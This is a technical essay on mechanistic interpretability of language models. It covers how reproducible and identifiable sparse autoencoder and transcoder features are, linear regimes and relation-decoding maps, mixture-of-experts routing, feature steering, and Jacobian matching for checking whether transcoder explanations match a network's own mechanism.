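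The search can't recover the order of the units or their scale. As Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, multiplying a ReLU unit's input weights by a positive number and dividing its output weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged. There is also an ambiguity about which side of the boundary the unit is on, because

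relu(z) = z + relu(−z)

A unit that is on for one set of inputs can therefore be swapped for one that is on for the opposite set, if something else supplies the linear term z. In an ordinary layer, the other units usually can't supply it, but a skip transcoder has a shared matrix that can supply any linear term. So for every skip transcoder with a feature for "this text is in French", there is another with exactly the same outputs and a feature for "this text is not in French". The sparsity penalty favours the first because French text is rarer than other text in most training data.

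The same approach can in principle extend to deeper networks, where the bends in later units' boundaries help reveal the order of the layers. It works only if every unit switches somewhere and enough of the boundaries cross.

This is an advantage of exact linear regions over learned descriptions, but it applies only to the network's own units, which anyone with the weights already has, and it doesn't show which regions to group into regimes. Models with smooth gates have no sudden jumps to search for.

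### Why the number of regimes is hard to learn

Even when the number of components is identifiable, it can be very hard to estimate. Suppose the data come from a single Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, but we fit an equal mixture of two Gaussians with variance 1, centred at −δ and δ. The correct answer is δ = 0. The mixture has mean 0 and variance 1 + δ² for any δ, so the clearest sign that δ is wrong is a small change in the variance.

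With 10,000 data points, the typical error in estimating the variance is about 0.014. A δ of 0.12 would be hard to detect because it changes the variance by about that much. We could estimate the centre of a single Gaussian to within about 0.01 from the same data. Reducing the error in δ tenfold takes roughly 10,000 times as much data, compared with 100 times for a single centre. Unnecessary components therefore make the positions of the others harder to learn.

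A more serious problem arises if real clusters don't have exactly the shape the model assumes. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, studied Bayesian mixtures, which assign a probability to each possible number of components. If the assumed shape is exactly right, the probability concentrates on the true number as the data grow. Cai and colleagues proved that, under conditions Gaussian mixtures generally meet, even a slight error in the shape makes the probability of any given finite number fall to zero as the data grow, so the estimated number keeps rising.

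The reason is that several Gaussians can approximate an irregular cloud better than one. A common rule of thumb charges a model half the logarithm of the number of data points for each extra parameter. Suppose an extra component has ten parameters and improves the fit, measured by the log-likelihood, by 0.01 per data point:

| Data points | Improvement in fit | Charge for ten parameters | Does the extra component win? |
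|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 35 | no |
| 10,000 | 100 | 46 | yes |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 58 | yes |

The improvement grows in proportion to the amount of data, while the penalty grows only with the logarithm of that amount. With enough data, any lasting improvement, however small, justifies another component.

Cai and colleagues found this pattern in simulations with up to 10,000 points. The estimated number of clusters settled on the right value when the clusters were Gaussian, but kept rising when they had a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Replacing 1% of the Gaussian data with Laplace data caused the same problem. They also analysed gene activity in about 3,000 mouse brain cells. With 100 cells, the estimate matched the accepted number of cell types, but it rose as they added more cells. Setting a maximum number of clusters doesn't solve the problem,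 because the estimate then typically moves towards the maximum.

Clouds of activations are very unlikely to be exactly Gaussian, and some concepts lie along curves. There may therefore be no correct number of components for an MFA. In most layers, Shafran and colleagues' reconstruction errors kept falling as the number of components grew, which fits this view. With ten times as much data, Carson and Reisizadeh might likewise have chosen more than four regimes of reasoning by the same criteria.

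An MFA can describe activations more and more accurately even as the number of regions loses any special meaning. The number in a statement such as "this layer has 8,000 regimes" therefore reflects the chosen level of detail, much as dictionary size does for an SAE.

### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Sparsity breaks the rotational symmetry that leaves a factor analyzer's axes undetermined. If only one feature is active at a time, every activation lies on a line through the origin, and each line gives the direction of one feature.

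When two features are active at a time, each activation lies in the plane spanned by their directions. If some activations contain features A and B and others contain A and C, the two planes meet along the line for A. We can identify the features because they recur in different combinations. If A and B only ever occur together, we can find their plane, but many pairs of directions within it would fit the activations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that, without further assumptions, no SAE objective based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate features that always occur together.

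*On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries* (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006) and *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) give exact conditions for unique recovery. Suppose each activation is x = A a, where the columns of A are m feature directions and at most k entries of a are nonzero. The main condition on A, the *spark condition*, is that no two different vectors a with at most k nonzero entries produce the same activation. Equivalently, every set of 2k directions must be linearly independent.

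The data also need enough variety. Aharon and colleagues required at least k + 1 activations for every possible combination of k features, with no accidental alignments between them. They also required any other dictionary that fits the data to satisfy similar conditions. Hillar and Sommer removed that requirement. Given suitable data, any dictionary of m directions that reproduces every activation exactly, with at most k directions active at a time, must consist of the original features, apart from their order and scale.

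For the dictionary of 20 directions and its 1,140 combinations of three, four random activations from each combination, or 4,560 in total, are enough. For the SAE-sized example of 32 active features out of 32,768, the same formula gives about 4 × 10^110 activations. Real SAEs are trained on far fewer, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that their features can be recovered uniquely. Unique recovery may still be possible, because the formula may give far more activations than necessary.

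#### Conditions that activations may break

Many combinations of features never occur in language, partly because some features depend on others, as "dog" depends on "animal". The planes for cats and dogs both contain the animal direction, so it can be recovered from their intersection. But the dog direction never appears without the animal direction, so the data determine only the plane that contains both, and "dog" could be almost any direction in that plane. Absorption, in which the dog feature incorporates the animal direction, is therefore partly an identifiability problem that the sparsity penalty resolves incorrectly.

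When features occur in only a few combinations, a list of regimes is favoured and its subspaces may be easy to recover, but the separate features are harder to recover. Features are easiest to recover when they combine freely, which is also when they have the greatest advantage over regimes.

Curved concepts can violate the spark condition. If the days of the week lie on a circle and each day has its own feature, seven directions share one plane, and any three of them are linearly dependent. The condition therefore fails whenever two features can be active at once. A block dictionary avoids this by treating the plane as a single unit, without specifying axes inside it.

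The basic theorem assumes an exact reconstruction and a known number of features. Later results allow some noise, but SAEs often leave a substantial part of the variance unexplained. Nobody knows the true size of a language model's dictionary either, if it has one.

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, make the best theoretical case that features can be recovered. They argue mathematically that networks trained to classify data learn representations that are a linear map of the hidden variables behind the data, and that sparse coding can undo this map if the variables are sparse. As an illustration, they show that the sum of an image model's activations for an elephant and for a pink ball is close to its activation for an image of both.

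The first step relies on the strong assumptions that training reaches the best possible solution and that the task depends on all the hidden variables. The second step needs something like the spark condition. The elephant example supports the claim that concepts add together in that model, but this doesn't establish that the combinations are varied enough to separate every concept.

### How far separate training runs agree

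To see how often SAEs find the same features, Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then matched each feature in one SAE to a feature in the other so as to maximize the average similarity. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions were both matched to the same feature, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

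Two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained on the small model Pythia-160M, shared only 42% of their features. Two with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Some unmatched features had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. SAEs with more features agreed less, and longer training increased agreement.

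Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations but shouldn't be treated as a complete list of the model's features. They attribute the disagreement to the training objective, which has many local solutions. That would make it a failure of optimisation, which a better procedure might fix.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, changing only the starting weights. On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. About half the features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about a tenth reappeared in no more than 5%. Their measure was looser than Paulo and Belrose's because it compared only decoder directions, and their SAEs had fewer features.

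The unstable features were individually unreliable but fell within similar subspaces in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that different runs often choose different axes for the same subspace, as rotated factor analyzers do. But by the study's measure, these subspaces occupied about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable features, so some overlap between runs is unsurprising.

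They also tested the explanation on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in general directions, and SAEs recovered nearly all of these in every run. The other 20 shared a single plane, and each had about a 25% chance of reappearing. Another procedure, which grouped examples with just one active unstable feature, partly recovered these 20. The data therefore evidently contained information about their axes that the SAEs did not use, so disagreement between runs does not prove that features are unidentifiable.

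The type of SAE also matters. In the table, a feature is stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the strongest features on each token.

| SAE type | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
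| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The methods in the last two rows explain the same amount of variance, but the TopK SAE has three times as many unstable features, so some of the instability must come from the method rather than the activations. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of unstable features in a TopK SAE levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion training tokens, so a shortage of data does not fully explain the instability.

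The disagreement has limited practical effects when people use the dictionary as a whole. Removing stable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from several runs, kept those most likely to reappear and, after brief further training, obtained an SAE that explained nearly as much variance as usual. But someone who wants to know whether a particular feature is real should check whether it reappears in other runs.

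Stability is not enough to show that a feature is real. The main directions of variation in a set of activations are almost perfectly reproducible, but few people would call them the model's concepts. However, when Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights as a control, most of the stable features disappeared, although automatic descriptions of the features could still score well. Measuring stability therefore reveals something about trained models that readable descriptions can miss.

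#### Different amounts of data

Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations from Gemma-2-2B with versions trained on 500 million. They used the same strict test as Paulo and Belrose:

| SAE type | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 28% | 41% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |

BatchTopK is a version of TopK that applies its limit across a batch of tokens. Even the smallest SAEs preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the full versions, so similar performance is weak evidence that two dictionaries contain the same features. The figures may also overstate how well fully independent runs agree, because two of the three matched pairs Ghosh and colleagues describe have the same feature number in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same weights.

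Looser matching can be misleading. For the BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million activations, the encoder and decoder directions gave the same partner for 67% of features, but most of those partners were not very similar. In one ReLU example, a feature for words about cancer and medical research was matched with one that responded to mathematical expressions and code.

#### The same dictionary on related inputs

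Consistency within a single dictionary is a separate question from agreement between runs. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) compared the set of features active on a noun before and after adding up to five adjectives. If features add together, "yellow shovel" should keep the features for "shovel" and gain some for "yellow". Wide SAEs behaved this way on artificial data, but on real text the sets changed much more than the meaning of the phrases would suggest, and features of the original noun disappeared.

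This is evidence against the simple sums that the uniqueness theorems assume, but it doesn't show that a second run would find different features. The model may represent "shovel" differently after "yellow", since attention carries information from the adjective to the noun. TopK SAEs can't fully pass this test because their number of active features is fixed, so each new one has to displace an old one.

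Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, found similar changes when they searched for paraphrases that disrupted the 20 strongest features. They measured overlap as the number of features two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. In Gemma 2 2B, replacing one word with a synonym reduced the overlap from 1 to an average of 0.78 for SAEs and 0.57 for transcoders. Rephrasing whole sentences reduced it to 0.54 and 0.31. Some of this change may reflect real changes in the model's computation, because even one-word replacements changed GPT-2's prediction 21% of the time in their experiments.

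#### Testing regions and linear maps

These agreement figures all come from sparse dictionaries, so they don't measure how stable MFAs or MOLTs are. A fair test would have to ignore differences that don't affect the description. For an MFA, researchers could check whether pairs of activations that share a region in one run also share a region in another, then compare the matching regions' centres and subspaces. Comparing individual directions would make an MFA look unstable even if its axes had only rotated within the same subspace.

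Comparing MOLTs across runs needs similar care, because each transform is a product U V, and replacing U with U R and V with R⁻¹ V gives the same product for any invertible matrix R. Researchers should therefore compare the products, the inputs that open each gate, and the total map that the active transforms apply to each input. If the totals match across two runs but are divided differently, the layer's overall map is reproducible but its division into transforms isn't. If the totals differ on ordinary text, even the overall map isn't reproducible, which is a more basic problem than how to divide it.

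## Whether a person can understand a regime

Even if every training run found the same regimes, people might not be able to understand them. Suppose a method reports that a layer has a regime for Spanish text. A reader can tell from that label when the regime applies, but to understand it they also need to know what its map does to an activation and how that map differs from the maps for similar text, such as Portuguese.

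Most of the encouraging results so far concern labels of this kind. Shafran and colleagues' high interpretability scores for MFAs measure how well people understand where an activation lies. MOLT's gates were about as readable as features, but many of its transforms remained unclear.

### When a regime applies

Some deployed language models already sort their inputs into groups, using mixture-of-experts layers in which a router sends each token to a few experts. Each expert is a small nonlinear network, not a regime with one linear map. But the routing is part of the network itself, which makes it a good test of whether people can describe such groups.

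In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) labelled hundreds of experts in three models. For each expert, they gave a language model the 20 passages in which the expert added most to the residual stream, along with the words the expert's output promoted, and had it write a one-sentence description. They then had a second language model use the description to predict which of 20 new passages activated the expert, as half of them did. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The labels tended to describe narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX documents, rather than broad subjects such as biology.

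Herbst and colleagues also checked whether the labels describe what the experts do. They generated test sentences for 30 experts in the model OLMoE. In one, "We need to address the elephant in the room", they expected the expert to act on "the" and promote "room". In most cases the expert was among the eight largest contributors to the target word. But OLMoE uses only eight of its 64 experts on each token, so this result shows little more than that the router chose the expert.

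In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) found instead that experts tend to cover several subjects. They took the 20 SAE features that best predicted the use of each expert and sorted the features' descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert's 20 features fell into about 11 groups on average. They would all have fallen into one group if the expert covered a single subject, and into about 17 if they had been chosen at random. One expert responded both to instructions in C code and to herbs and spices.

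They then had a language model describe each expert from a larger set of 45 predictive features, and compared these descriptions with other methods on the same test:

| Basis of the description | F1, gpt-oss-20b | F1, OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse features that predict the expert | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Passages where the expert adds most (Herbst and colleagues' method) | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| List of tokens that often use the expert | 0.30 | 0.34 |

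These scores are much lower than 0.8 partly because the test is harder. Herbst and colleagues used equal numbers of positive and negative passages, so answering "active" every time would score 0.67. Only 15% of the passages in Lasy and colleagues' test were positive, so the same strategy would score 0.26. Herbst and colleagues also took their positive passages from the cases where the expert had its strongest effects.

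Both findings can be true if a short label fits an expert's strongest effects but not most of the tokens it handles. Someone who wants to know when the model uses an expert would then need a longer description, and the best one in this comparison is a list of sparse features.

In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) offer a reason the groups are hard to name. A router is a linear map, so it must send tokens with similar activations to similar experts, whether or not a person would group those tokens together. When they compared different models' answers to the same maths question, the experts used overlapped by about 60%, no more than for answers to different questions.

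### Three ways to summarise a matrix

Once we know when a regime applies, we still have to describe its map. For GPT-J, an open model whose activations have 4,096 numbers, one map is a matrix with more than 16 million entries. A small example shows how people can summarise a matrix and how each summary can go wrong.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and the coordinates stand for "France" and "food". Each concept promotes the other in recipes and suppresses it in sports reports.

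| | Recipes | Sports reports |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix rows | (3, 1) and (1, 3) | (3, −1) and (−1, 3) |
| Strongest singular direction | (1, 1), strength 4 | (1, −1), strength 4 |
| Other singular direction | (1, −1), strength 2 | (1, 1), strength 2 |
| Output for "France", (1, 0) | (3, 1) | (3, −1) |
| Output for "food", (0, 1) | (1, 3) | (−1, 3) |
| Rows after subtracting the average map | (0, 1) and (1, 0) | (0, −1) and (−1, 0) |

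Golden described frozen maps by their *singular vectors*, which are pairs of input and output directions ranked by strength. They summarise a map well if a few pairs are much stronger than the rest. But singular vectors have to be at right angles to one another, which a model's concepts don't have to be. In this example, the input and output directions in each pair are the same, and both pairs mix France with food, so neither corresponds to a concept we started with. If two pairs have equal strength, we can also rotate them without changing the map, as with the local axes of an MFA.

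The ranking can also mislead because it doesn't account for which inputs occur. If activations in recipes varied mostly along (1, −1), the direction with strength 2 would produce most of the variation in the output, even though it ranks second.

We can instead look at what the map does to *known features*. In the table, this immediately shows that "France" promotes "food" in recipes and suppresses it in sports reports. With overlapping features it is less clear. Suppose the dictionary also has a feature for "wine" with the direction (0.6, 0.8). In recipes, the connection from "France" to "wine" has strength

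0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6

A map that tripled every activation would give 1.8, because the directions for "France" and "wine" overlap. Only the other 0.8 comes from the link between France and food. Thousands of overlapping features produce many such false connections, and Lindsey and colleagues suspected that their transforms had this problem. A dictionary of 32,000 features also has about a billion pairs, so a summary that lists them all contains some 60 times as many numbers as the matrix itself. The method is therefore practical only for a few chosen features, such as those active on one prompt, and it misses anything the dictionary leaves out.

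Subtracting the *average map* from a regime's map shows what is special about that regime. In the example, the average map triples both numbers, and the difference is a swap, added for recipes and subtracted for sports reports. This is the clearest of the three summaries, but it depends on how we take the average. If 90% of the text were recipes, the average would be close to the recipe map. The difference would then be 0.2 times the swap for recipes and −1.8 times the swap for sports reports, so recipes would look ordinary and sports reports unusual, although neither map had changed.

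### Maps for factual relations

Summaries are less necessary if a regime has an obvious job. Given the words "Miles Davis plays the", a language model has to get from its representation of Miles Davis to the word "trumpet". Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether one linear map could do this for every musician:

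o ≈ β W s + b

Here, s is the activation for the subject's last token at an intermediate layer, and o is the final activation from which the model predicts the answer. The researchers calculated W by averaging the Jacobians for eight example subjects, and b by averaging the matching constants. They then multiplied W by a number β greater than 1, because these maps underestimated how much the output changes.

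The dataset covered 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts, and GPT-J was tested on the facts it knew. For 48% of the relations, the map's answer began with the same word as the model's for most subjects. For the chief executives of companies, the first words matched less than 6% of the time, even though the model knew the answers.

Hernandez and colleagues also used the maps to change the model's answers. They calculated from the inverse of W how to change the activation for Miles Davis so that the model would answer "guitar", then checked whether it did. They kept only the larger singular values, because the small ones otherwise outweighed the useful part of the edit. This is a good test of whether a map captures what the model does, because researchers use the map to predict the effect of a change before they make it.

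Relation decoding is the best example of regimes that people can understand. A person can recognise when a map applies from a phrase such as "the capital of" and describe what the map does by naming the relation. However, each map summarises many layers, including attention, so it doesn't show that any single MLP has such a regime.

#### Whether the names are right

A map that gives correct capitals might not be specific to capitals. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) checked this in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* by applying each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. Three maps, which give the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree or a personality trait, were largely interchangeable, and each gave about 65% correct answers on any of the three relations. The occupation map did better on personality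 traits than the trait map did. The map for a word's first letter also worked on superlatives, probably because "largest" starts the same way as "large".

They conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as gender or country, and not individual relations. A name like "gender of an occupation" is therefore too narrow, and testing the map only on occupations wouldn't reveal this. A regime's name needs the same kind of check, using inputs from outside the regime.

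Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, question whether the relation is the right thing to name. In OLMo-3-7B, they found that a relation's linear map matched the model's answer for 87.5% of countries' capitals but only 7.5% of people's fathers. They then built a readout with no information about the relation by averaging Jacobians for one type of subject, such as countries, using the neutral prompt "… is known for". Across 28 relations, how highly this readout ranked the model's answers correlated at 0.74 with how well the relation's own map worked.

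This suggests that a linear map works well for capitals because a country's activation already makes its capital prominent, rather than because "the capital of" selects an especially linear computation. Some high scores have simpler explanations. When the model was asked which university a person attended, its first word was "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map could often be right without identifying the university.

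Rohweder and colleagues also rewrite the map in a form that shows how much depends on its constant:

answer ≈ average answer + β × average of J_i (s − s_i)

The s_i are the example subjects, and J_i is the Jacobian at s_i. Without extra scaling, the map gives nearly the same answer for every subject because the average answer dominates. Someone who studied only the matrix would miss this, so a description of a regime should include its constant.

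The choice of examples also matters. The fact that a person is French stands out when they are compared with Spanish people, but not with other French people. The average map in the recipe example likewise depends on which examples are chosen.

Other recent findings differ on how common these maps are. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) found that linearity varies with the model, the layer and the phrasing of the relation. If "the capital of" and "whose capital is" need different maps, they belong to different regimes even though they mean the same thing. But *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) used more examples per relation and found linear encoding where the Jacobian method had reported none. Some of the failures may therefore come from estimating a map from only eight examples.

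### Comparing neighbouring regimes

The clearest descriptions of how regimes differ come from small ReLU networks trained on tabular data. In *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020) listed every linear model such a network used on its training data. They then merged neighbouring regions with similar coefficients and fitted a new linear model to each group.

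A network trained on 80% of a credit dataset's 9,871 records had 7,423 linear models, each for a different region of the input space. That is nearly one per training record. Merging reduced them to a single linear model that was about as accurate on new data as the network, so the separate regions had no useful meaning of their own.

A network that predicted defaults on home loans had 62 regions, which merged into three:

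| Group of borrowers | Share of loans | Defaulted | What distinguishes the linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle credit quality | 85% | 46% | Credit score and loan size relative to the home's value matter most |
| Low credit quality | 11% | 90% | Being behind on payments matters most |
| High credit quality | 3% | 15% | Loans made after the financial crisis are safer |

The effect of time also differs across the three models. Among borrowers with low credit quality, those who have gone longer without defaulting are less likely to default, but among borrowers with high credit quality, they are more likely to. Sudjianto and colleagues compared the regions by drawing a vertical axis for each input variable and a line for each region, so a reader could see at once where the coefficients differed.

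The final three models were fitted to the actual loan outcomes, so they describe the data and may not describe what the network does. The merged models were slightly more accurate than the network on new loans, which is useful to a bank but doesn't make them a better account of the network.

This example is also much easier to understand than a language model. The 55 inputs have names such as "credit score", and there is only one output, so each map is a short list of coefficients with known meanings. In a language model, the inputs and outputs of a layer are thousands of unnamed numbers. Researchers could draw the same kind of plot using sparse features as the axes, but its accuracy would depend on the features.

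### Feature labels leave out the effect too

Earlier, we said sparse features have an advantage because a person can often guess what a feature stands for from the text that activates it. We can use that guess to predict when the feature will be active, but perhaps not what changing the feature will do.

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active on text such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained a disclaimer. Turning the feature up reduced this to 34.4% at a moderate strength and to zero at twice that strength. If the label described the feature's effect, the percentage should have stayed the same or risen. At the moderate strength, the model began to talk like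 a philosopher, describing itself as deep in contemplation.

Much of that text was repetitive, and only 12 of 96 answers passed a test for varied, unrepeated wording. A feature in Gemma-2-2B with a similar label gave a cleaner result. When the researchers turned it down, the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, and the share written as "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%. Nearly 90% of these answers passed the wording test. The label described the text that activated the feature, but nothing in it suggested that turning the feature down would produce answers written as "we".

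A feature's effect can also depend on other features. Suppressing any one of three Qwen features left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. Suppressing all three at the same strength produced some recipes with headings and placeholder codes in place of the ingredients. This happened in 7 of 72 outputs across all the prompts, but in none of 360 when the researchers suppressed five other sets of three features. Labels based on steering one feature at a time would miss this combined effect.

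These results narrow the gap between features and regimes. For both, the text that activates one shows only when it applies, so we have to find out separately what it does. A feature still has a simpler immediate effect because it adds one direction, whereas a regime's map can give a different output for every input. But how that direction affects the model's words depends on its strength, the other active features and the later layers.

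The study doesn't show that most labels are misleading. It used very strong steering, and a planned check of 50 features in Qwen found no other coherent switches like these. That check may have missed some, because strong steering often made the text repetitive before its style changed.

### Whether people can predict a linear model

Researchers often treat linear models as easy to understand. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants saw descriptions of New York apartments and guessed the price a linear model would predict, then saw its prediction and estimated the real price. The model used either two or eight features of an apartment, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden. All versions made the same predictions, except for one unusual apartment.

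People predicted the model's output best when they could see two coefficients, less well when the coefficients were hidden, and worst when they could see eight. A regime's map in a language model has millions of coefficients, so showing people the map is very unlikely to help.

Seeing the coefficients also made people worse at noticing a mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it predicted far too high a price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the coefficients followed this prediction more closely than people who couldn't. The difference nearly disappeared when people read a note that the apartment was unusual, which suggests that the coefficients had distracted them. Explanations based on regimes need a similar warning, because an MFA assigns even very unusual activations to some region.

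*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) found that explanations of another linear model, which classified text by the words it contained, did not help people predict its output. Participants could edit the text and see how the predictions and explanations changed, but their guesses were still only slightly better than chance.

Neither study involved regimes in a language model. For a direct test, researchers could give one group of people a description of a regime and another group an equally long list of sparse features. Both groups would predict how the model's output changes when someone replaces a word in the input. The test should include replacements that move the input into a neighbouring regime, because a description that works only inside one regime would fail there.

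## Which explanation matches the network's own mechanism

An explanation can help people predict a model's output and still be wrong about how the model produces it. Merge sort and bubble sort, for example, return the same sorted list for any input. Merge sort splits the list into smaller and smaller pieces and then merges them, while bubble sort swaps neighbouring items until none are out of place. To tell them apart, we have to stop them partway and look at the half-sorted list, or change something inside one of them and see what happens.

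Olah uses sorting to make the same point about transcoders. A transcoder could match a layer's output on every possible input and still work differently, like the skip transcoder with a "not French" feature in place of a "French" one. Comparing outputs could not show which feature is the right one, whatever inputs were used.

Olah thinks replacing the network one layer at a time limits how far a transcoder can depart from the network's own mechanism, because each transcoder has to produce the right activation at its layer. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to have the same memory contents after every step would probably be the same program. But a transcoder could still use a different mechanism to compute a single layer's output.

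### A transcoder that memorises

Olah's example is a network that computes the absolute value of each number in a list:

y_i = relu(x_i) + relu(−x_i)

In the training data, some numbers in each list are zero and the rest are spread evenly between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this network finds the correct units, two for each number. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs copies of one list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder now learned an extra feature that adds

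p · relu(λ (p · x) − b)

to the output, where λ and b are constants. This feature recognises p and outputs p. The transcoder's features for the first three numbers also rotated slightly, so that they stayed off when p appeared. The original network has no unit for p.

The sparsity penalty explains the change, because the network uses three units on p and the transcoder can now use one. Olah found that memorisation depended on the product of how often p appeared and how strongly training rewarded sparsity.

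The outputs for p itself give no sign of the problem. Take λ = 1 and b = 2, and look at the first three numbers only:

| Input | Network's output | Output of the memorised feature |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |

Each of the network's outputs depends only on its own input, while each of the transcoder's depends on all three inputs. This can be seen in the Jacobians at p. The network's has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the memorised feature's has ones everywhere.

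Olah therefore tried Jacobian matching, with this penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖_F²

Computing this directly for a real layer would take a lot of computation, but it can be estimated with random vectors. If the entries of v are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared length of (J_MLP − J_transcoder) v equals the quantity above. In the example, the difference between the Jacobians has six ones off the diagonal, so the sum of squares is 6. Multiplying it by v gives (v2 + v3, v1 + v3, v1 + v2). Each of these three entries has mean 0 and variance 2, so the average squared length is also 6. Training can use a new v each time, without computing the full matrices.

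Adding this term removed the memorised feature, but the features for the first three numbers were still slightly rotated, so the fix was incomplete even in a toy network.

A transcoder can also get around a penalty on activity by using features that adjust the Jacobian while contributing almost nothing to the output. For example, relu(100z − 99.99) is only 0.01 at z = 1, so the penalty is small, but the feature's slope there is 100. Olah found that a penalty closer to a simple count of active features helps.

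A perfect match may not be desirable. Suppose a feature is spread across ten neurons that also help represent other features. Olah expects the layer's Jacobian to contain one strong direction for that feature and nine weak ones that only reflect the sharing, and a good explanation should leave out the weak ones. Olah describes the note as very preliminary.

Jacobian matching also can't detect every difference in mechanism. Two functions that agree on every input have the same Jacobian wherever it exists, so the French and "not French" transcoders would both pass. A poor match is a reason to doubt an explanation, but a good match doesn't prove that it has the network's mechanism right. This limit applies to both explanations, including the MOLTs whose Jacobians matched a layer's better than transcoders' did.

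### Circuits that lose their middle steps

The line-breaking graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku used a *cross-layer transcoder*. Each of the transcoder's features reads the activation at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This avoids listing the same concept again at every layer, but it loses the safeguard that Olah described, because one feature can do the work of several layers.

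*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows that a cross-layer transcoder can turn a multi-step computation into a sum of single steps, in a toy network that computes a logical function in a known way. The outputs stay correct, but the explanation omits the intermediate steps. The paper also finds that common sparsity penalties can encourage this.

For example, a two-layer network might take four true-or-false inputs, a, b, c and d. The first layer computes whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and the second layer checks whether both are true. Only four of the 16 possible inputs give "true", so a cross-layer transcoder can use a separate first-layer feature for each of those four inputs and have that feature write the final answer directly to the second layer's output. It then needs no second-layer features, which reduces the number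 of active features.

This shortcut gives the right answer on all 16 inputs, so we need an intervention to distinguish it from the network's own mechanism. If we erase the first layer's results before the second layer uses them, the network can no longer compute the answer, but the shortcut predicts that nothing will change.

The paper reports preliminary evidence that, in real language models, ordinary and cross-layer transcoders sometimes suggest sharply different circuits for the same behaviour. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in two public cross-layer transcoders, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. This is hard to interpret, since a feature that correctly summarises work shared by several layers wouldn't resemble one neuron either.

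Linear maps that span many layers, like the one from "Miles Davis" to "trumpet", have the same weakness. We can't tell from such a map's accuracy how many steps the model used.

### Features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski also asked which transcoder features correspond to something in the MLP. They call a transcoder feature a *neuron feature* if its encoder and decoder directions both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. They count a neuron's positive and negative activity separately because, in a gated MLP, the two occur on different inputs and push the output in opposite directions.

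Some transcoder features copy neurons. In 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, these features made up between 4% and 31% of the dictionary in the second half of each model's layers, but between 14% and 59% of the active features. Much of the transcoders' activity therefore copies neurons, although researchers introduced transcoders because neurons seemed so hard to interpret.

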